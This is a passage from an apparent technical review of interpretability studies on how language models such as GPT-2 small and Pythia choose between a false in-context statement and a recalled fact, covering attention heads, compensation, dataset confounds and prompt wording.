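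Whether attention to the false word favours copying or recall depends on which heads are involved. In the scaling experiments, Ortu and colleagues got more recalled answers by strengthening attention to the false word in two heads that lower its score. Jin and colleagues made the recalled answer more likely by blocking attention to the false capital in every head in the window, including those that copy it. The two results appear contradictory but are compatible if copying outweighs suppression, because removing both effects then helps the true answer.

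There is little evidence on what changing attention to the subject does. Jin and colleagues' experiment covers one relation and two similar models, and it measures the probability of the model's own answer, not the gap between that answer and the counterfactual one. When blocking attention to the subject makes "Paris" less likely, the lost probability could go to "Rome" or to other words. No one seems to have strengthened attention to the subject in "Redefine" prompts, or blocked it there and counted all three kinds of answer.

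The two blocking methods also differ in how they affect the remaining attention weights, which matters more when the prompt contains a false answer. Geva and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues block attention before the softmax, so the remaining weights grow. Jin and colleagues set the weight itself to zero, which leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a head puts 0.5 of its attention on the subject, 0.3 on "Rome" and 0.2 elsewhere. Blocking the subject before the softmax raises the weight on "Rome" to 0.6. If "Paris" then becomes less likely, part of the drop may come from extra copying rather than lost recall. Jin and colleagues' method avoids this problem because the weight on "Rome" stays at 0.3.

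### How later heads compensate

All these interventions let the rest of the model recompute, so they measure a *total effect*: the *direct effect*, which is what the changed head adds to the final logits, plus the effects that pass through later components, which can counteract the change. The first-order calculation covers only the direct effect, and its errors give a rough idea of how large the other effects might be.

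GPT-2 small's average gap couldn't be much above 9 even if every attention block in layers 5 to 10 contributed as much as the strongest one. Most contribute less, so the average is probably much smaller. Scaling both heads by 5 should reduce the gap by about 7.8, enough to put "Paris" ahead of "Rome" in most prompts. Yet "Rome" remained the answer in 3,177 of the 6,098 prompts Dotsinski and colleagues tested. Variation between prompts probably explains some of this, and compensation may explain some of the rest.

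L11H10 is the most likely source of compensation because it tends to suppress a word less once L10H7 has suppressed it. Suppose L11H10 normally gives "Rome" 0.6 of its attention, and strengthening L10H7 reduces this to 0.2. Multiplying this attention by 5 then produces a weight of 1.0 instead of 3.0, so L11H10 contributes a third of what the first-order calculation predicts.

On ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues found that up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the model's prediction error passed through L11H10. When they removed L10H7's influence on later components but kept its direct effect, the error rose, as one would expect if L11H10 then suppressed words that L10H7 had already suppressed. Letting L11H10 receive L10H7's output as usual cut that rise by about half. However, the output probabilities as a whole changed little, which surprised them.

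Removing a copying head can make other heads compensate in two ways. On McDougall and colleagues' task about names, removing the original copying heads made later suppressing heads attend less to the name and made *backup heads*, which can copy the name themselves, attend more to it. If the same happens with "Rome", switching off L9H6 and L9H9 could leave many answers unchanged even though the two heads do much of the copying in a normal run.

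Later components may also respond differently to different kinds of prompt. Li and colleagues removed the attention block, the MLP or the whole layer at each of Gemma's 26 layers in turn, under three kinds of prompt. Removing the attention block favoured the recalled answer under all three at only 6 layers, removing the MLP did so at only 1, and removing the whole layer had no consistent effect at any layer. They suggest that a component's influence depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream.

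Scaling a head while holding every later component at its output from the normal run isolates the head's direct effect. Subtracting that effect from the effect of ordinary scaling gives the part due to later components. L11H10 offers a partial shortcut because only the last MLP follows it, so no other head can respond to the change. Scaling L11H10 alone should therefore come close to the first-order prediction, while scaling L10H7 alone should fall short if compensation is strong. Without such a comparison on the "Redefine" prompts, it is unclear how much compensation contributes to the limit of about 50 percent.

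## Whether the prompts test recall or reading and repetition

"Paris" counts as a recalled answer only if the model had to retrieve it. In the running example it did, because the word does not appear in the prompt. But many of the "Redefine" prompts name a product such as the Honda Aviator and ask which company makes it, so the model can read "Honda" off the prompt. Similarly, a model may give the counterfactual answer, "Rome", because the second sentence repeats the first verbatim, rather than because it relies on the prompt more than on its memory.

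### Answers inside the subject's name

Campregher and colleagues found the true answer in the subject's name in 62.3 percent of GPT-2 small's 10,000 prompts and in 28.6 percent of Pythia-6.9B's. They suspect the selection rule caused the difference. Ortu and colleagues meant to keep only facts that the model completes correctly, and a small model gets many of those right only because the name contains the answer. The larger Pythia also completes harder facts.

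When the researchers multiplied the fact-favouring heads' attention to the false word by 10, GPT-2 small gave the true answer for 71 percent of the prompts with such a hint but only 23 percent of those without one. So most of the "recall" this intervention produces in GPT-2 small probably comes from reading the prompt.

Pythia-6.9B depends much less on hints. Without any scaling, it gave the true answer for about 30 percent of the prompts whose subject doesn't contain that answer, the same as its rate over the whole set. Roughly seven in ten of its recalled answers therefore came from prompts where it could not have read the answer from the name.

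### What this does to the subject position

Ortu and colleagues took the recalled answer's high logit at the subject position in the early layers of GPT-2 small as a sign of recall. But in "Honda Aviator" that position contains the token "Honda", and in GPT-2 the logit lens tends to give any token a high score at its own position, as it does with "Rome". For prompts with a hint, the true word may be readable at the subject position, and the false word at the counterfactual position, only because those words appear there.

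Dotsinski and colleagues found evidence for this when they sorted the GPT-2 prompts by topic with an automatic classifier. Vehicles and computers made up over half of the set. Nearly all of those prompts are about which company makes a product, and the product's name usually begins with the company's. For vehicles, the trace closely matched the original one. Prompts about arts and entertainment are usually about a celebrity's citizenship or a film's original language, and for these neither answer had a high logit at the subject position.

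The topics also differ in the kind of fact tested, which confounds the comparison. GPT-2 small may recall facts about celebrities less well than facts about car makers, which would also lower the true word's logit. A better test would trace the 3,771 prompts without a hint separately, but no one seems to have published that. Hints also don't fully explain why the first MLP raises the true word's logit at the subject position, since a token's starting vector should already give that token a high logit before any MLP runs.

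In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the recalled answer is most readable at the end of the first relation, such as the first "is in", rather than at the subject. If the GPT-2 result came from reading, we would expect a weaker signal at the subject in Pythia, because fewer of its prompts contain a hint and it has separate input and output matrices. But Pythia's result doesn't show that it stores nothing about the fact at the subject, because the plain logit lens can miss information there that a better lens detects.

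### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

The case for the subject position also has support from outside the "Redefine" prompts, because Meng and colleagues and Geva and colleagues intervened on sentences that contain no false statement. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined a standard set of 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. In none of these prompts did the subject contain the answer, so that problem seems specific to the "Redefine" sets.

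They also found other shortcuts. A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because the name sounds Swedish, without having learned anything about the author. To detect this, Saynova and colleagues asked the model in which city or country the name is common, and checked whether its answer to the original prompt was among the top ten predictions. They also replaced the subject with "he", "she" or "it" to see whether the rest of the sentence was enough to suggest the answer. Of the 1,209 prompts, 155 failed only the first test, 335 failed only the second and 20 failed both, so the model may not have needed the fact for 510 of them. The tests show only that a shortcut was available, and the model may well have known some of these facts.

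Saynova and colleagues then built new sets of prompts that separate these cases. They counted a prompt as *exact recall* if its subject was fairly well known, they detected no shortcut, and the correct answer was among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases. For shortcuts, they used invented names, so there was no fact to recall. For guesses, they took answers that appeared in the top three for only one paraphrase.

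Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in GPT-2 XL reduced the answer's probability by up to 80 percent for exact recall and 40 percent for guesses, and hardly at all for shortcuts. In causal tracing, the MLPs at the subject's last token were decisive only for exact recall. These results support the view that models recall facts through the subject, at least when there is a fact to recall and no false statement competes with it. However, the GPT-2 XL evidence covers only 191 different facts, in sentences that all begin with the subject.

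A mixture of prompts, only a third of them exact recall, gave nearly the same causal-tracing graph as exact recall alone. The "Redefine" traces are also averages, so a pattern from one kind of prompt could look like a property of all of them. Blocking attention to the subject would not separate reading from recall in the "Redefine" prompts, because the model needs to attend to "Honda Aviator" to do either.

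### The faulty filter

The "Redefine" sets also contain facts that the models do not complete correctly. Dotsinski and colleagues counted 4,821 such facts out of 10,000 for GPT-2 small and 863 for Pythia-6.9B. So for nearly half of the GPT-2 set, the copied answer did not replace a correct answer that the model would otherwise have given.

There must have been some selection of prompts, because GPT-2 small correctly completed only about 500 of 8,346 similar sentences from the MQuAKE dataset, or 6 percent, compared with 52 percent here. The higher figure may reflect a looser rule that only required the true word to score higher than the false one. None of the GPT-2 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested ever produced the right author of a book, yet each scored the right author above a wrong one at least half the time. Chance alone would give half, so passing the looser test can be very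 weak evidence of recall.

The main results held when Dotsinski and colleagues reselected the prompts with a stricter filter. In both models, attention blocks still contributed more to the logit gap Δ than MLPs did, a few heads still dominated, and the heads on both sides still attended to the false word.

In GPT-2 small, the recalled answer was also still most readable at the subject position in the early layers. This only weakly supports the original claim, because stricter selection doesn't remove prompts whose subject's name contains the answer. It may even increase their share, since GPT-2 small is more likely to complete a prompt correctly when the prompt contains a hint.

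The two flaws may also overlap, which would affect Campregher and colleagues' comparison because it used the original sets. Most of the 3,771 prompts without a hint could be among the 4,821 that GPT-2 small doesn't complete correctly. If so, the true answers it gave for 23 percent of the prompts without a hint might cover nearly all the facts in that group that it can recall, and many of its third answers might be what it would have written anyway. Neither reproduction reports how many prompts without a hint the model can complete correctly.

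### Repeating the sentence word for word

Campregher and colleagues tested repetition by rewriting the two sentences separately. Besides the normal form, they used "Consider the Eiffel Tower. It is in Rome." and "Many people know the Eiffel Tower. It is in Rome." The table shows the number of prompts, out of 10,000, for which an unmodified GPT-2 small gave the true answer.

| First sentence | Second: normal | Second: "Consider" | Second: "Many people know" |
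|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 412 | 603 | 749 |
| "Consider" | 2,186 | 45 | 259 |
| "Many people know" | 1,928 | 761 | 10 |

In every row and column, the number is lowest where the two sentences have the same form. It also falls as the repeated passage gets longer, from 412 to 45 to 10. This is the clearest evidence that repetition itself makes GPT-2 small copy, because the facts are the same in every cell. Even so, the model gave the true answer for at most 22 percent of the prompts. The relation, such as "is in", appears in both sentences in every version, so an induction head can still find a match.

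Turning the second sentence into a question removes more of the repetition. An unmodified GPT-2 small gave the recalled answer on 49.8 percent of Dotsinski and colleagues' question prompts, compared with 5 percent when the sentence was repeated. However, they selected the 4,329 question prompts separately, requiring the model to answer the question correctly without the false statement, and added some new prompts from CounterFact.

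Selection alone is unlikely to explain the rise. Only 304 prompts in the repeated-sentence set produced the recalled answer. If all of them had passed into the question set, they would make up 7 percent of it. The added prompts could have raised the share further, but Dotsinski and colleagues do not report how many there were.

The opening word matters much less. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced only "Redefine" in the 6,098 GPT-2 prompts from their stricter selection. "Assess" and "Validate" gave the most recalled answers, at 6.4 and 6.3 percent, followed by "Redefine" at 5.0, "Verify" at 4.3, "Fact Check" at 3.4 and "Review" at 1.9. With this many prompts, the differences are too large to be due to chance. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that "Assess" and "Validate" imply doubt about the statement that follows. But "Verify" implies doubt just as much, and it gave fewer recalled answers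 than "Redefine", so GPT-2 small is probably not responding to the meaning of these words in any simple way.

### How far wording can move the answer

Fouilhé and colleagues varied the wording much more widely, using false statements about capitals and 31 models. After "The capital of Poland is London.", the prompt continued in one of five ways:

- "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:"
- "The capital of Poland is"
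- "Poland's capital is"
- "I learned that the capital of Poland is"
- "Of course, the capital of Poland is"

For each model, the paper compares the wording that produced the most recalled answers with the one that produced the fewest. The difference was 6.6 to 16.4 percentage points in the GPT-2 models, 22.6 points in Pythia-160M, 89.8 points in Pythia-12B and 95 points in Qwen3-14B, which had the largest. The abstract gives a maximum of 80 points, which may be left over from an earlier test on Pythia alone that had a similar result. These figures compare only the two cities' probabilities, so an answer counts as recalled if the true city scored above the false one, even if a third word scored higher than both.

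Qwen3-14B gave the recalled answer 0 percent of the time with the question, 71 percent with the repeated sentence and 95 percent with "Of course". In GPT-2 small, by contrast, a question helped recall. Qwen3-14B was further trained to follow instructions, and a statement followed by a question looks like a reading exercise, so the model may treat the statement as the text to answer from. Removing the repetition can therefore make copying more likely if the new wording suggests that the answer should come from the prompt.

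The last two wordings also show that repetition isn't the only influence in Pythia. Both end with "the capital of Poland is", the same words used in the false statement. When 128 tokens of unrelated prose came before them, the share of counterfactual answers was close to 100 percent for "I learned that" in most Pythia models, but at most 20 percent for "Of course" in Pythia models with at least 1.4 billion parameters.

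The small differences in the GPT-2 models are surprising, given that a question raised GPT-2 small's recalled answers by about 45 points in Dotsinski and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that Dotsinski and colleagues kept only facts that the model gets right, while Fouilhé and colleagues included every country. Another likely reason is that a country's name seldom contains its capital, so GPT-2 small could rarely read the true answer from the prompt. Part of its large improvement on the CounterFact questions may therefore come from copying a company from the product's name instead of copying "Google".

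When the false statement appeared twice before the question, every Pythia model gave the counterfactual answer 85 to 97 percent of the time, and four or eight copies added little. A single statement gave 29 percent in Pythia-2.8B and 54 percent in Pythia-6.9B. These prompts end in "A:", which doesn't occur in the false statement, so an induction head matching the final token can't explain the extra copying.

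The effect of text between the statement and the question depends on what the text is about. In Pythia-6.9B, 128 tokens about plant cells raised the share of counterfactual answers from 54 to 81 percent, but 128 tokens of true statements about other countries' capitals lowered it to 36 percent. The true statements may lead the model to recall real capitals, or they may give it other cities to copy.

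Distance from the question doesn't explain the effect of the prose. When Fouilhé and colleagues put the prose first, with the false statement right before the question, Pythia-2.8B's share of counterfactual answers fell from 92.5 to 40.7 percent. If the model mainly copied whatever it had read last, the share should have risen. Outside Pythia, the effect of the same prose varied from an increase of 22.8 points in one Ministral-3 model to a decrease of 38.8 points in another. By contrast, a fluent passage that supported the false claim increased copying in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points.

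### Which parts of the layer trace depend on the prompts

The wording clearly affects the final size of Δ and can also change its sign. With the question format, the two answers had almost equal average logits in GPT-2 small, and the recalled answer had the higher average logit in Pythia-6.9B. Dotsinski and colleagues conclude that larger models are less prone to blind repetition, because the question lowered the final logit by about 20 percent in GPT-2 small and by less than 10 percent in the other two models. But a percentage change in a logit has no fixed meaning, because logits have no absolute scale. Measured by Δ, the wording had a large effect in Pythia too, because it reversed the average order of the answers.

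The peak at the subject position in GPT-2 small depends on which facts are chosen, and the list of important heads does too, though less strongly. In topics with few prompts, such as arts and law, Dotsinski and colleagues found that slightly different heads contributed most and that the counterfactual answer had higher logits throughout the network. A list of heads drawn from the full set of prompts therefore mostly reflects prompts about products and their makers.

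The late separation of the two answers is much less sensitive. It still appeared with the stricter selection of facts, and Dotsinski and colleagues saw a similar pattern of competition with questions in all three models they tested. Fouilhé and colleagues also found it with negated statements and added prose when they traced 31 models with the logit lens. The question results for GPT-2 small are the weakest of this evidence, because an average gap near zero could result from large gaps in opposite directions and so not show when the answers separate on individual prompts.

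In prompts with a hint, however, the late separation may be between two words copied from the prompt. If GPT-2 small copies "Honda" from the product's name and a false company from the first sentence, the trace shows when one copied word pulls ahead of the other, and recall may play no part.
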